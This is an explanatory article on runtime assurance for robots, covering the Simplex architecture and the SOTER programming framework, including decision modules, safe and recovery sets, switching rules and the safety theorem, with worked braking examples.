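# Runtime assurance frameworks for programming safe robots: SOTER and its successors

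## What is runtime assurance, and why do robots need it?

Runtime assurance (RTA) is a method for keeping a machine safe while it runs software that nobody has proved safe. A small, trusted program monitors the machine and overrides the untrusted software when the machine gets close to danger. Engineers have applied the method to aircraft, cars, spacecraft and walking robots, often under other names. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) built the method into a programming language for robots, and several later frameworks extend or repair its design.

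Robots need runtime assurance because people now build them from parts that work well most of the time but sometimes fail dangerously. A patrol drone, for example, runs a motion planner, which picks a route as a series of waypoints, and a lower-level controller, which flies the drone from one waypoint to the next. The planner may come from an outside software library, and the controller may come from the drone's manufacturer or from machine learning. Desai and colleagues sent a drone repeatedly round four points under the stock controller of PX4, an open-source autopilot. The controller favoured speed, overshot in fast manoeuvres and flew the drone into obstacles. A second controller, learned from data, followed a figure of eight closely on some runs and strayed dangerously on others. Both controllers were usable for most of the mission, so banning them would be wasteful even though trusting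 them is risky.

Testing alone cannot show that a safety-critical system is reliable enough. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only at a rate of about one in a billion flight hours, and no test programme flies that long (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe further problems with neural networks. The networks may receive inputs unlike their training data, attackers can alter an image or object in ways that people barely notice, and a single answer can come late because the hardware and software that run the networks are designed for a fast average response. Some researchers try to prove properties of neural networks directly, but Nesti and colleagues set that work aside and treat the network as untrustworthy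 by definition, as is usual in runtime assurance.

Research on runtime assurance often uses the terms "verify" and "certify", which have different meanings. Verifying a system means determining whether it meets its requirements. For a controller, this often involves a mathematical proof about a model of the robot, and the proof may not hold where the real robot differs from the model. Certifying a system means determining whether it conforms to the standards for systems of its class. Desai and colleagues use "certified" more loosely for a controller shown in advance to keep the robot safe, which "verified" would describe more plainly.

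### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, the basic RTA design, was developed for factories. In the early 1990s, many plants ran outdated control software because people were afraid to change it. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. Backup computers that vote on each output did not solve the problem. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the majority outvotes them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues instead let a new controller run under the supervision of a simpler safety controller that could take over. To demonstrate this, they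 balanced a pendulum upright on a moving cart and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, even if they introduced bugs. They reported that the changes could improve control but could not make it worse.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, then generalized the idea. *Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) described a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with a simple example, in which engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter an item, and they set a timer. If the fast program finishes in time, a quick check establishes whether the list is in order. If the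 list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts it, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

Robots are harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is "correct". Sha proposes checking what the command would do instead. The system rejects any command that might take it to a state from which the simple controller can't recover, and accepts all others, whether or not they are correct. He sees the same logic in the Boeing 777, which has a complex flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The complex controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the 747's laws can handle.

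A Simplex system for a robot has three parts:

- The *advanced controller* (AC) performs well and is unverified. It is often a learned program.
- The *safe controller* (SC) is simpler, usually slower or more cautious, and verified to keep the robot out of danger from any state in a known region.
- The *decision module* (DM) is a trusted monitor that runs at regular intervals and determines which controller's output reaches the robot.

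Names vary from author to author. Hobbs and colleagues write "primary" and "backup" controller; Nesti and colleagues call the decision module a safety monitor.

Sha's conditions for the scheme are that faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component must run on time and work correctly under every fault the designers have assumed. These conditions apply to the computer and its operating system as much as to the controllers, and a control engineer can easily overlook them.

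Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System of the F-16 fighter, is a Simplex system in which the advanced controller is the human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn over Arizona, and his jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues, who recount the event, note that the F-16 version can perform only this manoeuvre. Engineers can verify one fixed manoeuvre in advance, and pilots trust one that matches their training.

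### How the decision module knows when to switch

A *controller* is a program that turns information about a machine into commands for it. The *plant* is the physical machine, including its motors, wheels and body. The *environment* includes wind, slopes and slippery floors, which disturb the plant and which the controller can't command. The *state* is the set of numbers that describe the system at one instant, such as position, speed and battery charge.

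A delivery robot in a narrow corridor is 3 metres from a closed door and moving towards it at 3 metres per second. Its advanced controller is a neural network trained to deliver quickly. Its safe controller only brakes, at 2 metres per second squared. A vehicle that brakes at rate *a* from speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which is 2.25 metres here, so the robot can still stop in time. At 4 metres per second it would need 4 metres, so a crash would be unavoidable even though the robot had not yet reached the door.

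Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate two sets of states. The constraint set holds every state that breaks no rule at this instant. The *safe set* is smaller: it holds the states from which the system, under a given controller, can go on obeying the rules for all future time. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set and not in the safe set. For the delivery robot at distance *d* from the door, the safe set consists of the states in which

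*v*² ≤ 2*ad*,

together with those in which it stands still or moves away. The formula contains the braking rate, so the safe set depends on the safe controller. Better brakes make it larger.

The decision module cannot simply wait until the robot reaches the edge of this set. It runs at intervals, and between two runs the advanced controller can issue any command that the motors can carry out. Suppose that the robot can accelerate as hard as it brakes. The worst command is then full throttle:

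| Time at full throttle | Speed | Distance left | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 m/s | 3.00 m | 2.25 m |
| 0.1 s | 3.2 m/s | 2.69 m | 2.56 m |
| 0.2 s | 3.4 m/s | 2.36 m | 2.89 m |

The *reachable set* contains all the states the robot could enter within a given time, under stated controllers. With any command allowed, the robot's reachable set lies entirely inside the safe set over the next 0.1 seconds, but not over the next 0.2 seconds. A decision module that runs every 0.2 seconds must therefore brake now, while one that runs every 0.1 seconds can leave the network in control until its next check if the brakes take effect immediately. Less frequent checks reduce performance because the module must switch to braking earlier.

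In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) states that a system has "high-confidence safety" when choosing the complex controller's command now will not stop the simple controller from ensuring safety later.

The calculation used only the range of commands the neural network can issue, and no other information about the network. This is the main attraction of RTA. Hobbs and colleagues observe that the safety proof gets no harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they retrain or replace that controller. They also caution that although RTA raises confidence in a system, its builders still need some confidence in the advanced controller.

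The calculation depended on the 3 metres and the 3 metres per second, but a robot cannot know such values directly. It relies on a *state estimate* of its position, speed and surroundings, computed from sensors that may be noisy or broken. Crenshaw notes that Simplex could not have protected the early pendulum from a corrupt sensor. Desai and colleagues assume that the programs which estimate the state are trustworthy and accurate within known bounds. This assumption is reasonable for a drone among mapped, motionless obstacles, but much stronger for a robot that must recognise pedestrians with a camera.

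### Switching, filtering, shielding and monitoring

Simplex is easily confused with several related techniques, including safety filters. Simplex switches between two controllers, so the robot's behaviour can change abruptly, as in a car that can intervene only by braking fully. A *safety filter*, in the narrower sense, adjusts each command as little as safety requires by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. Hobbs and colleagues use "safety filter" for all of RTA and call the narrower kind "active set invariance filtering".

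*Shields* come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A shield is an RTA mechanism that guards the system during training, when many trials would otherwise be dangerous. *Runtime verification* uses similar monitors to check whether a running system obeys its specification, but a monitor that only reports violations does not stop the robot from crashing.

### Nodes, topics and the Robot Operating System

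The delivery robot had one controller and one switch, but real robot software consists of many processes that run side by side. Most developers build it on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source platform that Desai and colleagues describe as the de facto standard. ROS processes, called *nodes*, communicate through *topics*, which are named channels to which one node publishes messages and any number of others subscribe. A node that steers a drone might run every 10 milliseconds, read the latest position from one topic and the next waypoint from another, compute a motor command and publish it on a third. Nodes don't need to refer to one another directly, so a developer can replace a planner without rewriting the rest. However, the software's behaviour now depends on timing. Nodes run at different rates and in varying order, and a fault may appear only under one rare ordering, which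 makes such software notoriously hard to test. A decision module in ROS is also a node, so it too must run on time and read fresh data.

### The gaps that motivated SOTER

Desai and colleagues identified three shortcomings in earlier RTA work. One was that existing systems either protected a single untrusted component or put one Simplex wrapper around the whole robot. If only the drone's planner is wrapped, an unsafe flight controller can still cause a crash. Wrapping the whole robot requires one safe controller that can plan, fly and manage the battery, and one decision module that can predict failures in all of these at once. Designing and verifying such a pair is difficult and may be infeasible. Desai and colleagues do cite exceptions. Schierman and colleagues had studied RTA at several levels of an unmanned aircraft's software, and a later design combined Simplex with contracts between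 components.

Most earlier projects also lacked programming support. They treated RTA as a design method, a diagram for engineers to follow, and offered no high-level language for building such systems from parts. The diagram gives little detail about how often each node must run, which topics the two controllers must share, or how to silence one controller when the other takes over. A team could therefore prove its switching rule correct and still lose the guarantee when implementing it.

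The last complaint was that existing techniques gave no principled and safe way to return control to the advanced controller. A robot that stays with its safe controller after the first alarm gives up the performance for which its builders chose the advanced one, while a robot that returns too early may have to switch again at once. Desai and colleagues make this complaint in their introduction, but later in the same paper they say only that "most" earlier work dealt solely with the switch to safety. The weaker claim is accurate, because some systems and models already had return rules. Auto GCAS hands the aircraft back as soon as it is clear of the terrain, and Crenshaw's decision rule lets the complex controller resume whenever high-confidence safety holds. Desai and colleagues set out to make the return condition a part of the program that every protected component must declare, and to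 prove that handing control back under it is safe.

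## How does a programmer write a protected module in SOTER?

A SOTER program, like a ROS program, is a collection of nodes that exchange messages through topics. SOTER adds a declaration that bundles two controllers with the rules for switching between them. Desai and colleagues illustrate the language with the software for a drone that patrols a city.

The drone's software has three layers. The *application layer* chooses the next place to visit and must keep returning to every surveillance point. Below it, the motion planner picks the waypoints, and the *motion primitives*, which are short control routines, fly the drone between them. Desai and colleagues treat the planner and the motion primitives as untrusted. Programmers write the application layer in SOTER and test it before flight.

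The drone must never hit an obstacle, and it must land before its battery runs out. To simplify the setting, Desai and colleagues assume that the houses and cars never move, the drone has a complete map of them, and no wind blows. They protect the planner, the motion primitives and the battery, each with its own RTA module.

### Topics and nodes

The programmer first declares the topics. Waypoints are positions in three dimensions, so the topic that carries them needs a type with three numbers:

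```
type coord = (x: float, y: float, z: float);
topic NextWaypoint : coord;
```

The node that flies the drone then needs a name, a period in milliseconds, and lists of the topics it reads and writes:

```
node MotionPrimitive
period 10;
subscribes LocalPosition, NextWaypoint;
publishes Control;
```

The node's body follows in braces. It can be any sequential program that reads the subscribed topics, computes a result and publishes it. This node publishes motor commands on the topic `Control`. SOTER does not allow a node to publish on a topic it also reads.

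The node's declaration includes its period, which fixes in advance when the node runs, at 0, 10, 20 milliseconds and so on. In an ordinary ROS program, the rate is usually set inside the node's code, where other tools cannot easily find it. A SOTER compiler can read the periods of two nodes and compare them.

### The module declaration

To protect the motion primitives, the programmer writes a second node, `MotionPrimitiveSC`, which is the safe controller and also publishes on `Control`. An `rtamodule` declaration then ties the two nodes together. It has five entries:

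| Entry | In the drone's module | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced node | `MotionPrimitive` | Flies the drone fast, without any proof of safety |
| Safe node | `MotionPrimitiveSC` | Flies the drone cautiously and keeps it clear of obstacles |
| Period (Δ) | 0.05 to 0.1 seconds | Sets the time between two runs of the decision module |
| Recovery test | `PhiSafer_Mpr` | Returns true when the drone is in the recovery set φ_safer, where the advanced node may take over again |
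| Time-to-failure test | `TTF2D_Mpr` | Returns true when some sequence of commands could take the drone out of the safe set φ_safe within 2Δ |

The safe set has no entry of its own. The programmer expresses it only indirectly, through the code of the time-to-failure test.

The battery module shows what writing these tests involves, because its tests need only simple arithmetic. Its advanced node forwards the planner's route to the motion primitives, and its safe node lands the drone from wherever it is. The drone counts as safe while its charge *b* is above zero. Desai and colleagues work out two numbers before the flight. One is *T*_max, the charge needed to land from the greatest height the drone reaches. The other is *cost*\*, the most charge that any command could use in 2Δ. The time-to-failure test is then

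*b* − *cost*\* < *T*_max.

If landing takes 20% of a full charge and the most wasteful command uses 0.1% in two periods, the safe node takes over when the charge falls below 20.1%. The recovery test is *b* > 85%, so the drone must recharge before it resumes its patrol. Using the greatest height makes the takeover test cautious, and a drone flying just above the ground will land earlier than it has to. But it also means the decision module needs only one subtraction and one comparison.

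The tests for the motion primitives are harder to compute because the danger depends on the drone's position, speed and tilt as well as the shape of the obstacles. Desai and colleagues do most of the calculation before the flight, so the decision module only has to look up the answer.

### What the compiler generates

The programmer does not write the decision module. The compiler generates it from the declaration, as a node that runs once every Δ and applies three rules:

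- If the safe controller is in charge and the recovery test returns true, the advanced controller takes over.
- If the advanced controller is in charge and the time-to-failure test returns true, the safe controller takes over.
- Otherwise, the same controller stays in charge.

The generated decision module subscribes to every topic that either controller reads, but it publishes nothing. It switches between the controllers through a shared table that holds an on/off entry for each one. When a controller tries to publish a command, the runtime (the small C program that executes the nodes) checks the table and drops the command if that controller's entry is off. The decision module sets both entries in a single step, so one controller is always on and the other off. Each protected module starts with its safe controller on, and the advanced controller can fly the drone only after the recovery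 test has succeeded.

Earlier RTA designs required developers to write code by hand to disable one controller's output. In SOTER, neither controller contains such code, so a programmer can wrap an existing controller without adding logic for when to disable its output.

The compiler also translates the whole program into C, turning the topics and nodes into fixed arrays and functions. The C code can run on ROS or with MAVLink, a messaging protocol for unmanned vehicles. Desai and colleagues used the operating system's timers to start each node on time. They left the use of a real-time operating system, which is designed to meet such deadlines, for future work.

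### One cycle of a running program

Desai and colleagues define what a SOTER program does through a small set of rules, known as its operational semantics. The rules keep track of the current time, the nodes that are due to run now, the latest value on each topic, the memory of each node and the on/off table. Suppose that both controllers run every 10 milliseconds and the decision module every 100. The advanced controller is in charge, and the drone is drifting towards a wall. One cycle could go as follows:

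1. Every node that was due at 90 milliseconds has run, so the clock jumps to the next time in any node's timetable, which is 100. Both controllers and the decision module are now due.
2. The decision module reads the drone's state. The time-to-failure test returns true, so the module chooses the safe controller.
3. In the same step, it turns the advanced controller's output off and the safe controller's output on.
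4. Both controllers run. Each reads its topics, computes a command and updates its own memory, but only the safe controller's command reaches `Control`.

The clock then jumps to 110 milliseconds. New sensor readings can arrive between any two of these steps. The controller that is switched off keeps computing, so its memory is up to date when it takes over.

The rules do not fix the order in which nodes due at the same instant run. If both controllers ran just before the decision module at 100 milliseconds, the advanced controller would publish one more command, and the safe controller's first command would come at 110 milliseconds. If the safe controller ran only once every 100 milliseconds, the slowest rate SOTER allows here, that command would not come until 200 milliseconds. The time-to-failure test covers the next two periods because up to one period can pass before the decision module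 runs again, and up to another before the safe controller acts.

The rules depend on the assumptions that a node's code takes no time to execute and that every node runs exactly at the times in its timetable. Real computers don't perfectly satisfy either assumption, and an ordinary operating system's timer can fire late when the processor is busy.

### Testing the rest of the program

The decision module guards against bad commands from an untrusted controller, but it does not find mistakes in the application layer, such as a patrol that skips a surveillance point. To find those mistakes, SOTER uses a systematic testing engine inherited from the programming language P and the robotics framework Drona.

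*P* (Desai, Gupta and colleagues, 2013) describes a language called P, in which a program is a collection of state machines that send one another events. Programmers can compile and run the source code, or pass the same code to a *model checker*, a tool that explores the program's possible executions one after another. Microsoft used P to build the USB 3.0 drivers for Windows 8.1. *Programming Safe Robotics Systems* (Desai, Qadeer and Seshia) reports that P helped to find hundreds of timing bugs early in the design of those drivers.

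*DRONA* (Desai, Saha and colleagues, 2017) applied P to teams of mobile robots. According to the Drona project page, the framework took a few minutes to find bugs in a mail-delivery system that several hours of random simulation had missed.

SOTER's testing engine controls which node runs next and tries one order after another, whereas an ordinary test run covers only the order the computer happens to produce. When a run fails, the engine reports the sequence of choices that led to the failure, so the programmer can replay it.

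The engine cannot explore the inside of a neural network or the manufacturer's flight software, so the programmer replaces each with an *abstraction*, a short program that can give any response expected of the real component. The abstraction of the motion primitives, for example, ignores motors and air. It receives a waypoint and moves the drone there, staying close to a straight line. The engine then checks whether the rest of the software works for every response it tries.

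If the real component can do something that its abstraction cannot, a test that uses the abstraction will miss any failure that results. For components written in P, Drona can test whether the abstraction allows everything the real component visibly does. It cannot do this for third-party flight software written in another language.

Desai, Dreossi and Seshia (2017) dealt with this problem in *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics* by monitoring the assumption during flight. They assumed that a drone sent to a waypoint stays within a distance ε of the straight line until it comes within ε of the waypoint, and that it arrives within a time *t*. They estimated ε and *t* from more than 1,000 recorded trajectories, as functions of the distance and direction of travel. When they then checked 50 trajectories round a figure of eight, two broke the assumption. Their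 monitor therefore computed how close the drone was to breaking it, so that the software could react as the margin shrank.

The same work gives some evidence that systematic testing is useful. The patrol software had about 3,500 lines of P, and within a few minutes the model checker found that nothing prevented the drone from taking off with a low battery. Simulation had missed this because the simulator always started with a full battery. Several more hours of simulation found no new bugs except some at the interface between the P code and external C code. This is only one program, however, and a simulator that started with random battery levels might have found the same bug. The model checker may also leave some states unexplored, so a run without failures does not prove the program correct, which is why the method is also called "systematic testing".

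The 2017 monitor could warn an operator or trigger a fixed response, but nobody had proved that the response would keep the drone safe. In one simulation, it correctly detected that the drone had come within half a metre of an obstacle, but that was already closer than the rules allowed. SOTER's RTA modules pair the monitor with a safe controller that must take over before the drone leaves the safe set.

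### What the programmer must prove

Desai and colleagues write that the compiler checks whether each module is *well-formed*, meaning it satisfies the conditions under which SOTER's safety theorem holds. The compiler can check some of these conditions from the program text alone. It can compare periods to confirm that both controllers run at least as often as the decision module, and it can check that the two controllers publish on the same topics.

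The remaining conditions concern the physical robot. The programmer must establish that:

- the safe controller keeps the robot in the safe set from every state in that set, and eventually brings it to the recovery set;
- no sequence of commands can take the robot from the recovery set out of the safe set within 2Δ;
- the two tests in the declaration correctly compute what their names promise;
- the topics that the decision module reads contain enough information to run those tests.

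Desai and colleagues assume that the conditions on the safe controller and the recovery set can be checked, but they call the method for checking them "outside the scope" of their paper. This conflicts with their claim that the compiler checks well-formedness. Most plausibly, the compiler checks the periods and topics, and the programmer checks the rest with other tools. Desai and colleagues did this themselves when they used existing control-theory software to design the drone's safe controller and its switching test.

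The declaration contains no model of the drone, with properties such as its mass or the thrust of its motors, so the compiler cannot calculate where the drone could go. A programmer could write a time-to-failure test that always returns false. The test would have the right type, and nothing in the published description of the compiler suggests that it would reject the program. The decision module would then switch to the advanced controller and never switch back.

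This division of labour also determines which changes are easy. A programmer can replace the manufacturer's controller with a neural network by editing one entry, as long as the new node publishes on the same topics, runs often enough and needs no information beyond what the module already handles. Changing the period takes more work, even though it is a single number in the declaration, because the time-to-failure test looks 2Δ ahead and the recovery set must be safe for the same length of time. If a programmer doubles the period without recalculating both, the program still compiles, but the proof no longer applies to it.

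## Why does a well-formed SOTER module stay safe?

If a programmer establishes all of SOTER's conditions for a module, the robot provably stays in the safe set whatever its advanced controller does. The proof has four short cases, and the example of a robot driving straight at a wall illustrates them all.

### The switching rule

Desai and colleagues write Reach(*s*, ∗, *t*) for the reachable set from state *s* between now and time *t*. The star means that the controller may issue any command. Reach(*s*, SC, *t*) is the same set when only the safe controller issues commands. In this notation, the decision module switches as follows:

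- If the advanced controller is in charge and Reach(*s*, ∗, 2Δ) ⊄ φ_safe (the time-to-failure test), the safe controller takes over.
- If the safe controller is in charge and *s* ∈ φ_safer (the recovery test), the advanced controller takes over.

Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example moves towards a wall at 3 metres per second and can again brake or accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. Its safe set contains the states in which its distance *d* from the wall is at least *v*²/4, or 2.25 metres at this speed.

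The worst command is full throttle. After *t* seconds of it, the robot moves at *v* + 2*t* and has covered *vt* + *t*² metres. It is still in the safe set if

*d* − *vt* − *t*² ≥ (*v* + 2*t*)²/4,

which simplifies to

*d* ≥ *v*²/4 + 2*vt* + 2*t*².

The right-hand side grows with *t*, so only the end of the look-ahead matters. Setting *t* = 2Δ gives the distance below which the safe controller must take over:

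*d* = *v*²/4 + 4*v*Δ + 8Δ².

At 3 metres per second, the two periods Δ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5 seconds give very different results:

- For Δ = 0.1, the distance is 2.25 + 1.20 + 0.08 = 3.53 metres.
- For Δ = 0.5, the distance is 2.25 + 6.00 + 2.00 = 10.25 metres.

A computer-checked proof supports the formula. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They proved that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle if it accelerates only when its distance exceeds

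*v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*).

*A* is the robot's maximum acceleration, *b* is its braking rate, and ε is the longest time between its decisions. With *A* = *b* = 2 and ε = 2Δ, this is the same formula. The proof also covers robots that drive along curves. The proof requires the distance to be strictly greater than this value. The safe set in the example includes a robot at rest with its bumper touching the wall, so a real designer would add a few centimetres to the distance.

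### Why the rule looks two periods ahead

When Desai and colleagues describe the usual Simplex design, the decision module looks only one period ahead. SOTER's rule adds a second period to allow for the wait until the safe controller's next turn. With Δ = 0.1 seconds, and a safe controller that also runs every 0.1 seconds, the worst case looks like this:

| Time | What happens | Speed | Distance left | Distance needed to stop |
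|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The check just passes, and the advanced controller applies full throttle | 3.0 m/s | 3.53 m | 2.25 m |
| 0.1 s | The next check fails, but the safe controller has just missed its turn | 3.2 m/s | 3.22 m | 2.56 m |
| 0.2 s | The safe controller runs and brakes | 3.4 m/s | 2.89 m | 2.89 m |

The robot stops exactly at the wall.

If the rule looked only one period ahead, the first check would pass at any distance down to 2.87 metres. Starting from that distance, the same sequence of events would leave the robot 2.23 metres from the wall, moving at 3.4 metres per second and needing 2.89 metres to stop. It would hit the wall at about 1.6 metres per second, even though every component worked as designed.

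Looking ahead two periods can be more than necessary. If the safe controller runs every 0.01 seconds, it acts at most 0.01 seconds after the switch, so a look-ahead of 0.11 seconds would be enough. The robot could wait to switch until it was 2.93 metres from the wall. SOTER's rule still gives 3.53 metres because it allows for the slowest safe controller that the framework permits.

Other Simplex designs calculate their margin more simply. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique, in which engineers shrink the region from which the safe controller can recover. They base the margin on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step. SOTER's rule uses the reachable set itself, which is harder to compute but can make the rule less cautious.

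### The five conditions

Desai and colleagues define well-formedness by five conditions. In the table, δ is a node's period and O is the set of topics it publishes on. Reach applied to a set of states, rather than a single state, includes everything reachable from any state in the set.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P1a | δ(DM) = Δ, δ(AC) ≤ Δ, δ(SC) ≤ Δ | Both controllers run at least as often as the decision module |
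| P1b | O(AC) = O(SC) | Both controllers publish on the same topics |
| P2a | Reach(φ_safe, SC, ∞) ⊆ φ_safe | From any safe state, the safe controller keeps the system safe for ever |
| P2b | For every *s* ∈ φ_safe there is a time *T* such that Reach(*s*′, SC, Δ) ⊆ φ_safer for every state *s*′ in which the safe controller may have put the system at time *T* | From any safe state, the safe controller eventually brings the system into the recovery set and keeps it there for at least Δ |
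| P3 | Reach(φ_safer, ∗, 2Δ) ⊆ φ_safe | From the recovery set, no commands can take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ |

#### P2a and the choice of safe set

"Not touching the wall" defines the robot's constraint set, but it fails P2a as a safe set. If the robot is 1 metre from the wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second, no controller can stop it in time.

The mistake would also make the switching rule fail, because the decision module would apply the rule correctly but to the wrong set. It would check whether the robot could touch the wall within 2Δ. With Δ = 0.1 seconds, it would not switch until the robot was 0.64 metres away. Even if the robot braked at once, it would hit the wall at about 2.5 metres per second.

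The *viability kernel*, as Hobbs and colleagues use the term, is the largest set of states within which some controller can keep the system safe. For a vehicle approaching a wall, they derive it as the set of states from which full braking still stops the vehicle in time. The safe set used here is that same set, so a better safe controller could not make it larger.

Desai and colleagues are less careful about this distinction when they describe their drone. They define its safe set for avoiding obstacles as the region that no obstacle occupies, which leaves out speed. Read literally, this definition fails P2a for a drone flying fast towards a house, though their software may have accounted for speed.

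The battery module has the same problem. Its safe set contains every state with some charge left, yet a drone high in the air with 1% charge cannot land safely. The code avoids this danger because the time-to-failure test compares the charge with the amount needed to land instead of with zero. A proper safe set would contain only the states with enough charge to land from the current height.

#### P2b and the return of control

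A safe controller that can only brake satisfies P2a, because a robot that starts at least *v*²/4 metres from the wall stops before hitting it. To satisfy P2b, the controller must also bring the robot to a state in the recovery set.

By P3, the recovery set can contain only states from which the robot would stay safe through two periods of full throttle. Setting *v* = 0 in the switching formula shows that a robot at rest must be at least 8Δ² from the wall (0.08 metres for Δ = 0.1 seconds) to be in this set. In the worst case above, the robot stops at the wall itself, and braking won't move it away. It stays safe, but the recovery test never succeeds, so the advanced controller never gets control back.

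This failure is easy to miss in testing, because the robot often brakes earlier and stops well inside the recovery set. Adding a margin to the safe set would not help. If the safe set required the robot to stop at least 0.5 metres from the wall, the recovery set would require at least 0.58 metres, and in the worst case the robot would still stop at 0.5 metres, outside the recovery set. The safe controller has to move the robot away from the edge of the safe set, for example by backing it up slowly after it stops, if the space behind it is clear.

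P2b requires the robot to stay in the recovery set for a full period because the decision module checks only once per period. A robot that passed through the recovery set between two checks would not get its advanced controller back.

The printed formula for P2b is stronger than its explanation in words. The formula applies the requirement to every state in Reach(*s*, SC, *T*), which Desai and colleagues define to include every state from time zero onwards, including the starting state *s*. Read literally, the formula therefore puts every safe state in the recovery set. Together with P3, this would mean that no commands could ever endanger the robot. The table uses the weaker requirement from their explanation, which is recovery "after some finite time".

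### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 concerns an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true at every later step. The invariant, written φ_Inv, is true when either of these holds:

- The safe controller is in charge and *s* ∈ φ_safe.
- The advanced controller is in charge and Reach(*s*, ∗, Δ) ⊆ φ_safe.

The theorem states that if a well-formed module starts in a state that satisfies φ_Inv, every state it reaches also satisfies φ_Inv. The reachable set includes the current state, so the system is in the safe set in both cases of φ_Inv. SOTER starts each module with the safe controller in charge, so the programmer only has to make sure the robot starts in the safe set.

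The invariant is stricter while the advanced controller is in charge because that controller could take the robot out of the safe set. For example, a robot 2.25 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second is in the safe set, but any further acceleration takes it out. The invariant therefore requires that nothing the advanced controller does within one period can take the robot out of the safe set, which leaves the safe controller enough time to act.

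The proof considers one run of the decision module, at time *T*, and shows that the invariant holds until the next run at *T* + Δ. There are four cases:

1. *The safe controller is in charge and stays in charge.* The system is in φ_safe, and P2a keeps it there.
2. *The safe controller hands over to the advanced controller.* The recovery test has succeeded, so the system is in φ_safer. By P3, no commands can take it out of φ_safe before *T* + 2Δ. Until the next check at *T* + Δ, there is always at least one period left before that deadline, so the reserve is intact.
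3. *The advanced controller hands over to the safe controller.* The invariant held just before the switch, so any commands are harmless for another period. By P1a, the safe controller runs within that period. The advanced controller's last command may still drive the motors until then, but the reserve covers this. Once the safe controller has run, P2a keeps the system in φ_safe.
4. *The advanced controller is in charge and stays in charge.* The time-to-failure test has returned false, so no commands can take the system out of φ_safe before *T* + 2Δ. At least one period is left before that deadline until the next check, which preserves the reserve.

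The same argument applies to every later run of the decision module, so the system never leaves φ_safe.

The wall example is the tightest form of the third case. At 0.1 seconds the robot is 3.22 metres from the wall, moving at 3.2 metres per second, and has exactly one period of reserve, all of which the safe controller uses.

None of the four cases uses P2b, and Desai and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't need it. The condition is meant to ensure that the advanced controller eventually gets control back. A module that violates only P2b is still safe, though it may be slow or stuck.

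The proof also doesn't depend on how often the advanced controller runs, because it allows for every possible command, but it does depend on the safe controller's period. P1b matters because a topic keeps its last value until a node publishes a new one. If the advanced controller published steering and throttle commands but the safe controller published only throttle commands, the advanced controller's last steering command would stay in force after the switch.

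### In what sense the advanced controller is a black box

The theorem holds whatever the advanced controller's code does, even if an attacker has replaced it with a program written to crash the robot, because the switching rule is based on the worst possible command at every instant.

However, the safety guarantee depends on knowing which commands are possible. Desai and colleagues state that the theorem covers the advanced controller only as long as its outputs belong to the assumed set. Without a limit on acceleration, the robot's reachable set would be unlimited, and no distance from the wall would be safe. *ULGEN* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023), a successor to SOTER, needs a similar assumption, in general requiring only that an untrusted controller's behaviour be reasonably bounded.

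Trusted code can limit the commands. Hobbs and colleagues describe *clamping*, in which a small function replaces any command outside the permitted range with one inside it. If a clamp limits the robot's acceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the neural network can output 50 without affecting the proof.

Tighter limits also let the robot get closer to the wall before the safe controller takes over. If the clamp limits the advanced controller's acceleration to 1 metre per second squared, while the brakes can still slow the robot at 2, the formula from Mitsch and colleagues gives a switching distance of 3.18 metres instead of 3.53.

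Desai and colleagues also mention calculating the reachable set from what the advanced controller actually does. This would be more precise, but engineers could no longer treat the controller as a black box. They would have to analyse it, and repeat the analysis every time they retrained it.

### Choosing the period and the recovery set

The programmer chooses Δ, and the choice affects how much of the time the advanced controller can run. For the robot, the formula gives these distances:

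| Period Δ | Switching distance at 3 m/s | Distance from the wall needed at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 2.87 m | 0.02 m |
| 0.1 s | 3.53 m | 0.08 m |
| 0.5 s | 10.25 m | 2.00 m |

With a period of half a second, the advanced controller cannot take over within 2 metres of a wall, even if the robot is standing still. If the robot can also reverse at the same acceleration, it needs 2 metres of clearance in front and behind. In a room less than 4 metres long, the recovery set is empty, so the advanced controller never runs.

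A shorter period reduces this loss but leaves less time for computation. The decision module has to finish its tests within each period, and P1a requires the safe controller to run at least as often as the decision module. Desai and colleagues also warn that a short period combined with a large recovery set can make the module switch controllers more often.

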